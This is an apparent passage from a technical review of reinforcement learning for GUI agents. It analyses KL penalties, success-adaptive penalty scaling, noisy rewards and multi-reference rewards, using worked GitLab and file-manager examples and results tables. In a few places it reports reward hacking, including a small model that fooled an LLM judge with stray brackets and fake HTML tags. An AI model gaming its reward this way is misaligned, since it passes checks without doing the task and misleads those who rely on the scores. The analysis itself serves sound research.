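*Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) derives the same form for a group of sampled outputs, but uses the previous round's policy instead of a fixed reference. The method then trains the policy to match this target directly.

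The formula gives every action with the same reward the same multiplier. In the table for the GitLab page, "Issues" has a reward of 1 and the other actions have a reward of 0. The ratio between the probabilities of the search bar and the wrong button therefore stays as it was in the reference policy.

| $\beta$ | "Issues" | Search bar | Wrong button | Valid actions in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
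| Reference policy | 30% | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 33.0% | 13.2% | 86.8% |
| 0.5 | 76.0% | 17.1% | 6.9% | 93.1% |
| 0.2 | 98.5% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 99.6% |

The wrong button becomes less likely in every row, because the reward favours one valid action and the probabilities of the other two shrink by the same factor. The harmful shift described earlier, in which the search bar fell to 0% and the wrong button rose to 40%, therefore can't be an optimum under the KL penalty. It can happen only before training reaches the optimum, or when learning on one screen changes behaviour on another.

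The coefficients used in practice are far smaller than those in the table. In Yang and colleagues' reward, a match earns 1.0 and a well-formed mismatch earns 0.1. At $\beta = 0.001$, the optimum multiplies the odds of a match by $e^{900}$, a number with 391 digits. Even at 0.05, the largest value they tested, the factor is about 66 million. GRPO strengthens this effect because its advantages for a match and a mismatch always differ by at least 2. So at every coefficient they tested, the optimum is nearly deterministic unless the reference policy almost never produces the match.

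The penalty must therefore work by changing how far and in what direction the policy drifts before training stops. Yang and colleagues train for 300 rounds of 256 screens each, slightly less than two passes through their data.

Even during such a short run, the penalty does little to oppose a consistent reward. Suppose there are two actions and the policy has moved from 50–50 to 90–10 in favour of the rewarded one. With large groups, the reward pushes the actions' scores apart with a strength of $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.3$. The penalty pulls them back together with a strength of 0.001 × 0.09 × 2.2, or about 0.0002, which is 1,500 times weaker.

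A KL penalty probably matters more where the reward gives no clear direction. When every output in a group earns the same reward, the penalty is the only part of the objective still affecting training on that screen. The usual token-level penalty also covers the written reasoning, which averages 210 tokens per step in Yang and colleagues' fine-tuning data. Their reward doesn't score this text, so its wording can drift for reasons unrelated to the task. No experiment has separated these effects in their agents, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

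### Training with and without the penalty

Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the KL coefficient $\beta$ at 0 and at 0.005, and a 3-billion-parameter model with $\beta$ at 0 and at 0.001. The two runs for each model started from the same checkpoint, and their training rewards largely overlapped. Without the penalty, entropy fell markedly, and scores on AndroidControl and AndroidWorld declined during training even as the training reward kept rising.

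They call this a form of reward hacking, but ambiguous rewards don't fully explain it. If the policy had only replaced valid alternatives with demonstrated actions, its step score on AndroidControl should have risen while task success fell, but both fell. That looks at least partly like ordinary overfitting, in which what the policy learns from its training screens doesn't carry over to new ones.

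They also compared four KL coefficients for the smaller model. "Four tries" is the share of steps on which at least one of four attempts matches the recording.

| $\beta$ | AndroidControl, one try | AndroidControl, four tries | Recorded web pages, one try | AndroidWorld success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.8% | 58.0% | 43.8% | 21.7% |
| 0.001 | 55.8% | 65.8% | 42.7% | 25.2% |
| 0.01 | 51.5% | 64.8% | 43.4% | 21.7% |
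| 0.05 | 49.8% | 66.1% | 41.4% | 20.0% |

AndroidWorld has 115 tasks, each worth 0.87 points, so the last column corresponds to 25, 29, 25 and 23 completed tasks. If every task were an independent draw with a 25% chance of success, the standard deviation would be 4.6 tasks, which is more than the four-task gap between no penalty and the best coefficient. Yang and colleagues report one figure per setting, without repeated training runs to show how much the results vary. A second pair of runs, without their modified fine-tuning stage, also differed by four tasks, with 20 completed at $\beta = 0$ and 24 at $\beta = 0.001$. The agreement between the pairs is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the penalty improves task success or show which coefficient is best.

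The evidence from AndroidControl is somewhat stronger. The penalty of 0.001 added 24 correct steps out of 398 in the first pair of runs and 26 in the second. On recorded web pages, though, the model without a penalty had the best single-try score of the four.

The clearest pattern is that extra tries help more as the penalty grows. On AndroidControl, going from one try to four adds 8.2 points without a penalty, then 10.0, 13.3 and 16.3 points as $\beta$ increases. This fits the entropy results, since a policy that has concentrated on one action will tend to repeat it on all four tries. The penalty therefore seems to preserve variety, but the score counts only matches with the recording, so it doesn't show whether the extra variety includes other valid actions.

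### Does the penalty make the step score more reliable?

Yang and colleagues also compared step scores with task success rates across intermediate checkpoints. The correlation was 0.89 with the KL penalty and 0.63 without it, so a linear fit accounts for 79% of the variation in task success with the penalty and 40% without it. The rank correlation was also higher with the penalty, at 0.83 compared with 0.53.

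These figures rest on only about 14 checkpoints per group, judging by the reported significance levels, and each group mixes models of both sizes. If the checkpoints were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 0.68 to 0.96 with the penalty and 0.15 to 0.87 without it. A standard test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.11, so a gap this large could plausibly be due to chance. But successive checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger.

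Yang and colleagues' grounding runs showed no late decline. The correlation between their two benchmarks, ScreenSpot-v2 and ScreenSpot-Pro, was even higher without a penalty, at about 0.98. This fits their view that an unambiguous, single-step task doesn't need one. But grounding differs from navigation in both ambiguity and number of steps, so comparing them can't separate the effect of ambiguity from that of compounding mistakes.

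Kaddour's experiments show that a KL penalty can help even when the task is unambiguous. He trained a small model to reverse sequences of tokens and rewarded it only when the whole answer was correct. Each sequence had one right answer, and the verifier made no mistakes. With sequences of seven tokens, GRPO's error rate was 14.5% with a KL penalty and 66.6% without one. With eight tokens, the rates were 27.6% and 92.5%. A random answer is rarely right on this task, so many groups contain no success and give the policy nothing to learn from. Training on hard GUI steps has the same problem, which could account for some of the penalty's benefit there.

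The kind of error in the reward matters too. Ackermann and colleagues trained models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with either a rule or a language model checking the answers. The language model was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of test problems each trained model solved, including results for gradient regularisation, an alternative to the KL penalty.

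| Verifier | Size of trained model | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language model | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the rule, the KL penalty didn't help and may have done harm, but with the judge it kept the larger model from collapsing. Without regularisation, the smaller model learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. The penalty discourages such tricks because the reference policy rarely produces them. On recorded screens, the main error is rejecting valid actions, so the large gains with a faulty judge are a poor guide to how much a penalty can help there.

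### When the reward points the wrong way

If the reward favours bad outputs over good ones, a KL penalty can limit the increase in bad outputs but can't reverse it. Rad and colleagues add a KL penalty to their model of noisy verifiers and find that training then settles at a stable mixture of good and bad outputs. The mixture depends on $J$, the verifier's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. When $J$ is positive, bad outputs end up rarer than in the reference policy. When $J$ is zero, their share returns to the reference level, and when $J$ is negative they end up more common, however large the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is. Their experiments didn't test this part of the theory, because they all used $\beta = 0$.

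The penalised optimum leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the reference policy produces bad outputs 20% of the time and $J$ is −0.1. The optimum then produces them 65% of the time at $\beta = 0.05$ and 21.6% of the time at $\beta = 1$. A stronger penalty brings the rate closer to 20% but never below it.

A recorded screen may have a wrong label, such as a mistaken click on "Merge requests". A KL penalty large enough to keep the policy from learning this mistake would also keep it from learning on screens with correct labels, because the same coefficient applies to all screens.

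### Moving the reference or changing the penalty

Resetting the reference to the current policy weakens the KL penalty. In the first period of training, the optimal policy is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, up to a constant factor. If the policy reaches this optimum and becomes the new reference, the optimum for the next period is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{2r/\beta}$. If every period reaches its optimum, the policy after $i$ periods is the same as the optimum for the original reference with a coefficient of $\beta/i$.

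Ackermann and colleagues found that resets can still work better than a smaller $\beta$. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used a separate reward model to compare the results with reference summaries. A 1-billion-parameter model won 78.1% of comparisons with resets and 62.2% with a fixed reference model, and no fixed coefficient they tried matched the resets. But resets made almost no difference for one of the four models in this test, and on a set of general instructions they did worse than a fixed reference model for two of three model sizes.

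For partly verifiable rewards, resets have another drawback. In the GitLab example with $\beta = 0.5$, the search bar's share falls from 50% to 17.1% in the first period. If that policy becomes the reference, the search bar's share at the next optimum is only 2.9%. Each reset carries the policy's loss of valid alternatives into the new reference. Resets address a penalty that has grown too strong, so they would also do little for Yang and colleagues' short runs with a tiny coefficient.

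Gradient regularisation drops the reference policy. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters increases the reward fastest, and its length measures how steep that increase is. Ackermann and colleagues subtract a multiple of the squared length from the objective, which steers training towards regions where small parameter changes hardly affect the reward. They argue that exploits tend to lie on sharp peaks in the reward. For example, a strange arrangement of brackets might fool a judge when a slightly different one would not.

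The method applies this idea by calculating the gradient, moving the parameters a small distance along it, calculating the gradient again and using the difference. In the mathematics runs, this increased the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the outputs. The method did better than the KL penalty in all four GSM8K settings. It also kept the smaller model from focusing on the easy reward for correct formatting at the expense of accuracy. That could be useful for GUI agents, whose rewards often include a format term too.

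The theory is harder to apply to clicks because it assumes that similar outputs deserve similar rewards, and moving a click by a few pixels can change it from opening an issue to deleting one. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring similarity by meaning instead, which would help. They also warn that the method could favour a region that is flat but wrong. A systematic false negative has no sharp peak to avoid, because every click on the search bar earns the same zero. The method might reduce overfitting on recorded screens, but it would not identify the search bar as valid.

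## How are penalties scaled by the success rate?

Yang and colleagues use a second safeguard alongside the KL penalty, called success-adaptive negative gradient scaling (SNGS). It shrinks the negative advantage for actions that don't match the recording, because those actions may still be valid.

SNGS leaves positive advantages alone and multiplies every negative advantage by

$$\lambda = \min(\lambda_0 + \kappa p,\ 1)$$

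where $p$ is the group success rate, the share of sampled actions that match the demonstrated one. The offset $\lambda_0$ sets the starting level and $\kappa$ sets how the factor changes with $p$. Because of the cap at 1, SNGS can soften a penalty but never increase it.

The 4-billion-parameter model uses $\lambda_0 = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 1.5$. If one of eight sampled actions on the GitLab page matches the recorded click on "Issues", $p$ is 0.125 and $\lambda$ is 0.5 + 0.19 = 0.69. The advantage of each of the seven other actions then goes from −0.38 to −0.26. With two matches, $\lambda$ is 0.875. With three or more, $\lambda$ is capped at 1, so SNGS leaves the advantages unchanged.

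Yang and colleagues chose different settings for each of their four models, given here as ($\lambda_0$, $\kappa$):

| Matches in 8 | 3B (0.9, 0.5) | 4B (0.5, 1.5) | 7B (1.4, −0.5) | 8B (0.5, 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.875 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 to 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 1 |

For the 3B and 7B models, the factor differs from 1 in only one kind of group, and by less than 4%, so the method has little effect on them. The 7B setting also has the opposite slope, so it reduces penalties when nearly everything matches. Yang and colleagues report that a positive $\kappa$ works well in most settings but warn that SNGS is sensitive to these numbers.

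When no sample matches ($p = 0$), the 4B and 8B settings also halve the penalty for malformed output as a side effect of the formula, even though malformed output is the only kind of miss that is certainly wrong. If one output in such a group is malformed, the format reward gives it an advantage of −2.65 before the halving.

### Why keep the penalties at all?

One could train on matches alone if matches are reliable and misses are not, but Yang and colleagues decided against this, partly because of evidence from mathematics. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 7,500 problems with eight responses each. One version learned only from correct responses and another only from incorrect ones. The table gives the percentage of test problems each model solved in one try and in at least one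 of 256 tries.

| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Correct responses only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect responses only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, with correct ones weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

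Training on penalties alone came close to GRPO on a single try and preserved more variety over many tries. Training on correct responses alone preserved less variety and left the model below its starting point at 256 tries. AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. The best overall method cuts the rewards for correct answers to a tenth and keeps the penalties at full size, which is the opposite of what SNGS does.

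Zhu and colleagues explain that when training lowers the score of a sampled wrong token, the softmax moves its probability to the other tokens, and the more likely ones gain most. A model that already favors good alternatives therefore shifts toward them. Suppose the GitLab policy clicks "Issues" 30% of the time, the search bar 50% and a wrong button 20%. A penalty on the wrong button moves probability to the two valid actions, but a penalty on the search bar moves some to the wrong button. The finding from mathematics depends on misses usually being wrong, which is uncertain on recorded screens.

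Penalties can do damage in mathematics too. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) made a single GRPO update on eight responses to one question and measured how much more likely the correct responses had become. They then reset the model before moving to the next question. For some questions, the correct responses became barely more likely or less likely. Without the penalties, the likelihood of many of these responses rose several times as much.

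The smallest gains came on questions where the rejected responses were nearly right, or had the right answer in the wrong format. Deng and colleagues attribute this to GRPO penalising every token of a rejected response equally, including those it shares with correct responses. Different outputs for the same screen also share a lot of text. A click on "Issues" and a click on the search bar can come with similar reasoning and the same JSON fields, so penalising one may also make the other less likely.

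Even so, removing every penalty lowered average performance by 1.3%. Deng and colleagues instead soften the penalty on the tokens that most reduce the probability of the correct responses. Their results support softening some penalties, but SNGS chooses which ones using only $p$.

### What does the group success rate reveal?

Yang and colleagues reason that as the policy concentrates on the demonstrated action, the remaining misses are more likely to be real mistakes. Four invented screens show when this works. The last column covers only groups with at least one match and one miss, and gives the share of them in which the 4B settings soften the penalties.

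| Screen | Match | Other valid action | Wrong action | Misses that are valid | Groups softened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One obvious route | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Two equally popular routes | 45% | 45% | 10% | 82% | 21% |
| Policy prefers the other route | 10% | 80% | 10% | 89% | 93% |
| Hard screen | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0% | 93% |

SNGS handles the first and third screens correctly, but it treats the hard screen like the third because both have a match rate of 10%. On the hard screen, it therefore softens the penalties for actions that are all wrong. On the second screen, where most misses are valid, SNGS usually does nothing because three or more samples match.

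The logic reverses if the recording rejects 30% of valid actions at random on every screen. If 12.5% of samples match, about 18% of samples are valid, and only 6% of the misses are valid. If 62.5% match, those shares rise to about 89% and 71%. Misses should therefore be penalized less as $p$ rises, so $\kappa$ should be negative. Real screens probably combine both patterns. Executing a sample of the rejected actions and plotting the share of valid ones against $p$ would test this, but the training rewards can't.

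GRPO already penalises a miss lightly when matches are rare and heavily when they are common. SNGS with a positive $\kappa$ therefore softens the mildest penalties and has little or no effect on the harshest. If seven clicks land on "Issues" and one on the search bar, the search bar click receives the full penalty of −2.65. Even the 7B setting only reduces this to −2.55.

Under SNGS, seven penalties of 0.38 add up to the same 2.65, so a policy that prefers the search bar receives the same total penalty as one that rarely uses it. But one large penalty may be riskier than several small ones. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) reports that as accuracy rises in mathematics, fewer failures carry larger penalties, which makes the corrections sparse and potentially unstable. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), a study of agents that call search tools,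 argues on theoretical grounds that a rejected response harms the accepted ones more if the model considered it unlikely or if it resembles them. A rare click on a second link to the same page could be both unlikely and similar to an accepted response.

### Why softer penalties may change little

Ordinary GRPO advantages add up to zero within a group. SNGS shrinks only the negative ones, so their sum becomes positive. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, derive what follows for a softmax policy. If $C$ is the sum of the group's advantages, the score of action $b$ changes by

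$$\Delta h_b = \eta\,(A_b - C\,\pi_b)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\pi_b$ is the action's probability and $A_b$ is its advantage, added up over repeated samples and zero if the group doesn't contain it. With ordinary GRPO, $C$ is zero and an unsampled action keeps its score. With SNGS, $C$ is positive, so every action loses a little in proportion to its probability. A valid action that the policy happened not to sample is therefore pushed down.

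This takes back most of the relief. Suppose the policy clicks "Issues" 12.5% of the time, the search bar 50% and a wrong button 37.5%, and that a group of eight contains one, four and three of these clicks. With the 4B settings $C$ is 0.83, and the pushes on the three scores are:

| Action | Ordinary GRPO | SNGS, advantages alone | SNGS, full change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Issues" | +2.65 | +2.65 | +2.54 |
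| Search bar | −1.51 | −1.04 | −1.45 |
| Wrong button | −1.13 | −0.78 | −1.09 |

The penalty on the search bar ends up only 4% smaller, although it looks 31% smaller. The other two pushes also shrink by 4%, so the update is 4% shorter but has the same direction.

As in the example, a factor on the penalties changes only the size of the average update, not its direction. This holds for any policy and any group size, as long as the rewards are yes or no and clipping and the KL term are left out. Let $m$ be the policy's true probability of a match. The gradient of the log-probability averages $\nabla m / m$ over matching outputs and $-\nabla m/(1-m)$ over misses, because the probabilities of matches and misses add up to 1. Rewarding a match and penalising a miss therefore both move the policy, on average, in the direction that raises $m$ fastest. So on a single screen, SNGS can't on average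 favour the search bar over the wrong button.

By the same argument, Zhu and colleagues' two one-sided versions have parallel average gradients on each problem, yet they produced very different models. The differences must come from factors the average leaves out: a group contains only eight of the many possible responses, training makes several updates on the same batch, and each version weights problems differently. SNGS could also work through these factors. In the example, it makes the push on the search bar depend less on which responses happen to be sampled. If six of the seven misses are search-bar clicks, SNGS changes the push from −2.27 to −1.97, and if only two are, from −0.76 to −0.93.

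Experiments are therefore a better guide than the average gradient, and the most closely related ones are evidence against SNGS. Yu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model as Zhu and colleagues, and either multiplied or divided the positive advantages by ten. Multiplying them made the policy's entropy collapse and gave worse results than the other methods beyond 16 tries on two of three benchmarks. Dividing them beat ordinary GRPO on all three, though it could destabilise training later, when confident wrong answers displaced correct ones. SNGS also shifts the balance towards positive advantages, as the harmful version did, but by much less. With the 4B settings, the ratio changes by a factor of at most 1.45, compared with 10 in the experiment. These results also come only from mathematics, where misses are more trustworthy.

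### Results with and without SNGS

Yang and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter model both ways:

| Test | Without SNGS | With SNGS |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld, task success | 39.1% | 42.6% |
| WebArena-Lite-v2, task success | 22.2% | 24.4% |
| AndroidControl, overall goal, one try | 59.8% | 62.3% |
| AndroidControl, overall goal, four tries | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| AndroidControl, specific instruction, one try | 87.7% | 86.4% |
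| AndroidControl, specific instruction, four tries | 92.0% | 93.0% |
| Recorded web pages, one try | 49.1% | 50.0% |
| Recorded web pages, four tries | 55.1% | 55.6% |

On AndroidWorld the gain is four tasks out of 115, again less than the typical chance variation of about five tasks at this level. The WebArena-Lite-v2 figures average four runs over 154 tasks, so the gain there is roughly 14 extra successes in 616 attempts. Repeating the test reduces the noise from testing a model, but not the chance variation from training it. The improvement on both live benchmarks is therefore only mildly encouraging.

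Results on AndroidControl are mixed on whether SNGS keeps the policy more varied, as one might expect if it protected valid alternatives. On high-level tasks, going from one try to four added 10.1 points without SNGS but only 6.3 with it, which fits Yu and colleagues' finding that a tilt towards positive advantages narrows the policy. On tasks with specific instructions, however, SNGS increased the gain from extra tries from 4.3 to 6.6 points.

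A second experiment compares the adaptive factor with constant factors on the 3-billion-parameter model. The last row shows the 3B model from Yang and colleagues' main results.

| Version | AndroidControl, overall goal | AndroidControl, specific instruction | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant factor of 0.75 | 54.5% | 86.7% | 19.1% |
| Constant factor of 0.9 | 52.3% | 87.4% | 20.0% |
| "Adaptive" | 55.8% | 89.5% | 25.2% |
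| Main 3B model | 57.3% | 85.9% | 25.2% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that no single factor can suit every screen. However, all seven scores they report for the "adaptive" version are identical to those of the $\beta = 0.001$ run in their KL experiment. They say that experiments unrelated to SNGS use plain GRPO with a KL penalty, so either the KL experiment used SNGS despite that description, or the "adaptive" scores come from a run without SNGS.

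The main 3B model, for which the paper lists SNGS settings, has different AndroidControl scores, which favours the second reading. If that reading is right, the comparison shows only that constant factors did worse than no scaling. The 3B model would also have completed 29 AndroidWorld tasks both with and without SNGS, as one would expect from a factor that is almost always 1.

The results with constant factors suggest that the comparison is noisy. A factor of 0.9 should shorten the average update by only 1% to 9%, depending on the group, but the model trained with it completed six fewer tasks than the "adaptive" version. That gap is more likely due to differences between training runs than to such a small change in the penalties.

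SNGS may not help the 8-billion-parameter model. Yang and colleagues list baseline scores for the 4B and 8B models in an experiment on adding grounding data. The 4B scores are those of the version without SNGS, so the 8B baseline probably lacks it too. That baseline scores 65.6% on AndroidControl's high-level tasks, while the main 8B model, with SNGS, scores 64.3%. The two are within 0.2 points of each other on the specific instructions and on recorded web pages. Nearly all the evidence in favour of SNGS therefore comes from the 4B model.

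### Other ways to use the success rate

Several groups working on mathematics have also made the size of an update depend on $p$, with quite different aims.

*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) goes much further than SNGS at low success rates. The researchers found that negative advantages drive a surge in entropy early in training, so they replace the group's average reward with a quantile. With the quantile set to 0.4, the policy learns only from successes in groups with a success rate of up to 60%, and only from failures in groups above 60%. About 80% of responses then have an advantage of zero. The method improved single-try accuracy on competition problems. On a recorded screen, it would not penalise the search bar while the policy still preferred it, but would penalise it more heavily than GRPO once the policy had mostly switched to "Issues".

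Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*, start from errors in the reward. They assume that each reward is flipped with a fixed probability $e$, estimate the true success rate as $t = (p-e)/(1-2e)$, kept between 0 and 1, and multiply all of the group's advantages by

$$w = (1-2e)\sqrt{\frac{t(1-t)}{p(1-p)}}$$

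This weight brings the observed advantages closest, on average, to the true ones. Lopsided groups get the least weight, because one wrong reward distorts them most. With $e = 0.15$ and eight samples, the weight is 0.70 for four matches, 0.57 for two or six, and zero for one or seven. When Shen and colleagues flipped 20% of the rewards, ordinary GRPO did not improve in 100 steps, while their version kept improving. Without added noise, their version raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 51.5% to 56.0%, counting the three best checkpoints of each run.

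That weight would protect a lone click on the search bar, but it would also discard a lone match, which is the most trustworthy signal a recorded screen provides. The assumption of symmetric errors is wrong for these rewards. If only valid actions can be misjudged, and at the same rate everywhere, the same derivation gives a weight that falls as $p$ rises, whereas the SNGS weight rises with $p$ when $\kappa$ is positive.

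*F-GRPO* (2026) also uses a weight that falls as the success rate $p$ rises, but its purpose is to stop the policy from reinforcing obvious solutions and forgetting rare ones. It multiplies all advantages by $(1-p)^\gamma$. Yu and colleagues tested a related version that divides advantages by $\sqrt{p}$ and halves the result. It did best on the hardest of their three benchmarks, while a version that favoured easy problems did slightly better on the other two. They concluded that training should move from easy problems to hard ones, and their final method changes the weighting during training.

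The table compares what these rules do to a lone match and a lone miss in a group of eight.

| Rule | Lone match | Each of the 7 misses | Each of the 7 matches | Lone miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| SNGS, 4B settings | +2.65 | −0.26 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| SNGS, 7B settings | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.38 | −2.55 |
| Wu and colleagues, quantile of 0.4 | +3.02 | 0 | 0 | −3.02 |
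| Shen and colleagues, error rate of 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *F-GRPO* with $\gamma = 1$ | +2.32 | −0.33 | +0.05 | −0.33 |
| Yu and colleagues, focus on hard problems | +3.74 | −0.53 | +0.20 | −1.41 |

For a partly verifiable reward, the *F-GRPO* row looks the most attractive. It keeps most of the push towards a lone match and cuts the penalty on a lone miss by seven eighths. Like the others, it treats valid and wrong misses the same, so it would also be slow to remove a rare but harmful click.

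*Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) uses a more flexible rule with separate coefficients for positive and negative advantages. In GRPO, the total weight of each peaks at a success rate of 50%, and the coefficients can shift each peak independently. One could use them to concentrate penalties at the success rates where misses are most reliable, but that again requires measuring how reliable misses are at each rate.

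Evidence from agents is scarce. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that weighting problems unevenly by success rate helps most when training starts from a model without prior fine-tuning, whereas GUI agents usually start from a model trained by imitation. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proposes a correction based on difficulty for mathematics and code. Both papers list agents as future work, and the second also lists noisy rewards.

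## Can the reward credit other valid actions?

KL penalties and softer negative advantages can limit the damage from a false negative, but they don't correct the reward. Correcting it requires more information than one recorded action provides. Researchers have tried listing several valid actions for each screen, executing the click to see what happens, and using another model to judge the action.

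### How common are valid alternatives?

Phone screens commonly offer several valid actions for a task. *MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025) took 508 recorded tasks from existing datasets and had two language models propose every action that could advance each task. Annotators then added missing actions and removed wrong ones, with a majority of three deciding each case. The 4,173 screens had 12,339 valid actions, or 2.95 per screen. On a screen with three valid actions, an agent that chose uniformly at random among them would match the recording a third of the time. Real agents probably match more often, because they share some of the demonstrators' preferences.

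Alternatives are rarer in grounding, where the instruction names the element. In *Right Click, Wrong Box*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured them by clicking on about 1,000 points per page of Gitea, a code-hosting site similar to GitLab, and about 700 per page of an online shop. They counted a target as disagreeing with its box when another element did the same thing as the target, when at least 10% of the box did nothing, or when the clickable area extended beyond the box. This happened for 17.7% of the 4,970 working targets on Gitea and 31.2% of the 1,224 in the shop. Most of the disagreements came from duplicates, such as a product's image and title that open the same page.

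The effect on rewards depends on how often models click on these alternatives. For three strong grounding models, 17.6% to 20.5% of the clicks that missed the box on Gitea still had the right outcome, as did 29.7% to 38.1% on the shop.

When Yuan and colleagues had people judge rejected clicks on ScreenSpot-v2, 14.4% of those on web pages were right, but only about 1% of those on phones and desktops were. Web pages often repeat a link, while a phone app usually has one control for each function. The low phone figure is compatible with the count of 2.95 valid actions per phone screen, because there may be three ways to begin changing a setting, but an instruction to tap a particular switch still has one right answer.

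### Rewarding the best match

Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *LiteGUI*, trained small desktop agents with a set $\mathcal{A}^*$ of valid actions for each screen. Their reward compares the sampled action $a$ with every action in the set and keeps the best score:

$$R(a) = \max_{a^* \in \mathcal{A}^*} \phi(a, a^*), \qquad \phi = \frac{10\,m_{\text{type}} + 5\,m_{\text{pos}} + 4\,m_{\text{val}}}{\text{sum of the weights that apply}}$$

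The three scores measure different parts of the match:

- $m_{\text{type}}$ is 1 if the action types match and 0 otherwise.
- $m_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 in the central part of the target's box and falls to 0.5 at its edge. Outside the box it is $0.5\,e^{-d/200}$, where $d$ is the distance to the box in pixels.
- $m_{\text{val}}$ is 1 if the text or key matches exactly, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 otherwise.

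The weights for position and value apply only if the listed action has them. A listed click has a type and a position, so its divisor is 15. A keyboard shortcut has a type and a value, so its divisor is 14.

Wu and colleagues give the example of a file manager that offers three ways to create a folder: a toolbar icon, a right-click menu and a keyboard shortcut. Suppose the recording contains a click on the icon. The table shows how four outputs score against the icon alone and against all three valid actions. It also lists the advantages the outputs would receive as one GRPO group. The right-click is 400 pixels from the correct icon, and the wrong icon is 40 pixels from it.

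| Output | Score, icon only | Advantage | Score, all three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click on the right icon | 1.00 | +1.21 | 1.00 | +0.58 |
| Right-click on empty space, valid | 0.02 | −0.96 | 1.00 | +0.58 |
| Keyboard shortcut, valid | 0 | −1.01 | 1.00 | +0.58 |
| Click on a neighbouring icon, wrong | 0.80 | +0.77 | 0.80 | −1.73 |

This function gives most of its credit for the action type, so with one reference, the update reinforces clicking the wrong icon and discourages two valid actions. Using the full set of references corrects both errors. But if the set contains a click, a click anywhere on the screen scores at least 0.67, so when a group has no valid output, the update still reinforces the output closest to being valid.

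The action score makes up 60% of the total reward, a planning reward makes up 30%, and format and length make up the remaining 10%. For the planning reward, a larger model reads the agent's written list of subtasks and scores how well it fits the task, the screen and the history. Human labelers agreed with 81% of the larger model's "good" ratings.

### What did the larger set change?

Wu and colleagues first trained a 2-billion-parameter model by distillation. The model learned from the probabilities a larger teacher model assigned to its outputs. The teacher also received the valid action closest to each output. Wu and colleagues then applied GRPO with different rewards. Lite-Bench is their own set of 160 live desktop tasks.

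| Training | OSWorld | Lite-Bench | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 6.04% | 32.35% | 40.16% |
| Distillation | 11.56% | 55.88% | 42.50% |
| Distillation, then GRPO with one valid action | 6.56% | 52.94% | 42.37% |
| The same, with the planning reward | 8.13% | 59.20% | 42.50% |
| Distillation, then GRPO with the full set | 11.84% | 60.58% | 42.69% |
| The same, with the planning reward | 13.24% | 63.13% | 43.13% |

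On OSWorld, GRPO with a single reference erased nearly all the gain from distillation. The full set prevented this loss but added only 0.28 points to the distilled model's score, or about one task in 361. Its benefit was clearer on Lite-Bench, at 4.7 points. The reward hardly affected scores on ScreenSpot-Pro, where each instruction has one target.

Each figure is the mean of five runs, but these appear to be repeated tests of one trained model, so averaging them doesn't remove chance variation from training. The five-point loss on OSWorld is too large to be testing noise, but the planning reward's extra 1.4 points could be.

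The single-reference reward did help when Wu and colleagues started from a model trained by supervised fine-tuning instead. It raised success from 3.25% to 3.77% on OSWorld and from 37.96% to 42.65% on Lite-Bench.

A reward that accepts several actions might keep the policy using more than one of them. To test this, Wu and colleagues sampled eight actions on each of 50 screens with more than one known valid action. GRPO with the full reward raised the share of valid samples from 57.25% to 63.75%. The average number of different valid actions per screen stayed at 0.66, which they take as evidence that the policy had not collapsed onto one choice.

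Their own figures suggest the opposite. An average of 0.66 over 50 screens means 33 different valid actions in total. For 63.75% of all samples to be valid, at least 32 screens must have had a valid sample. So the model found two different valid actions on at most one screen. On every other screen, it repeated a single valid action or found none.

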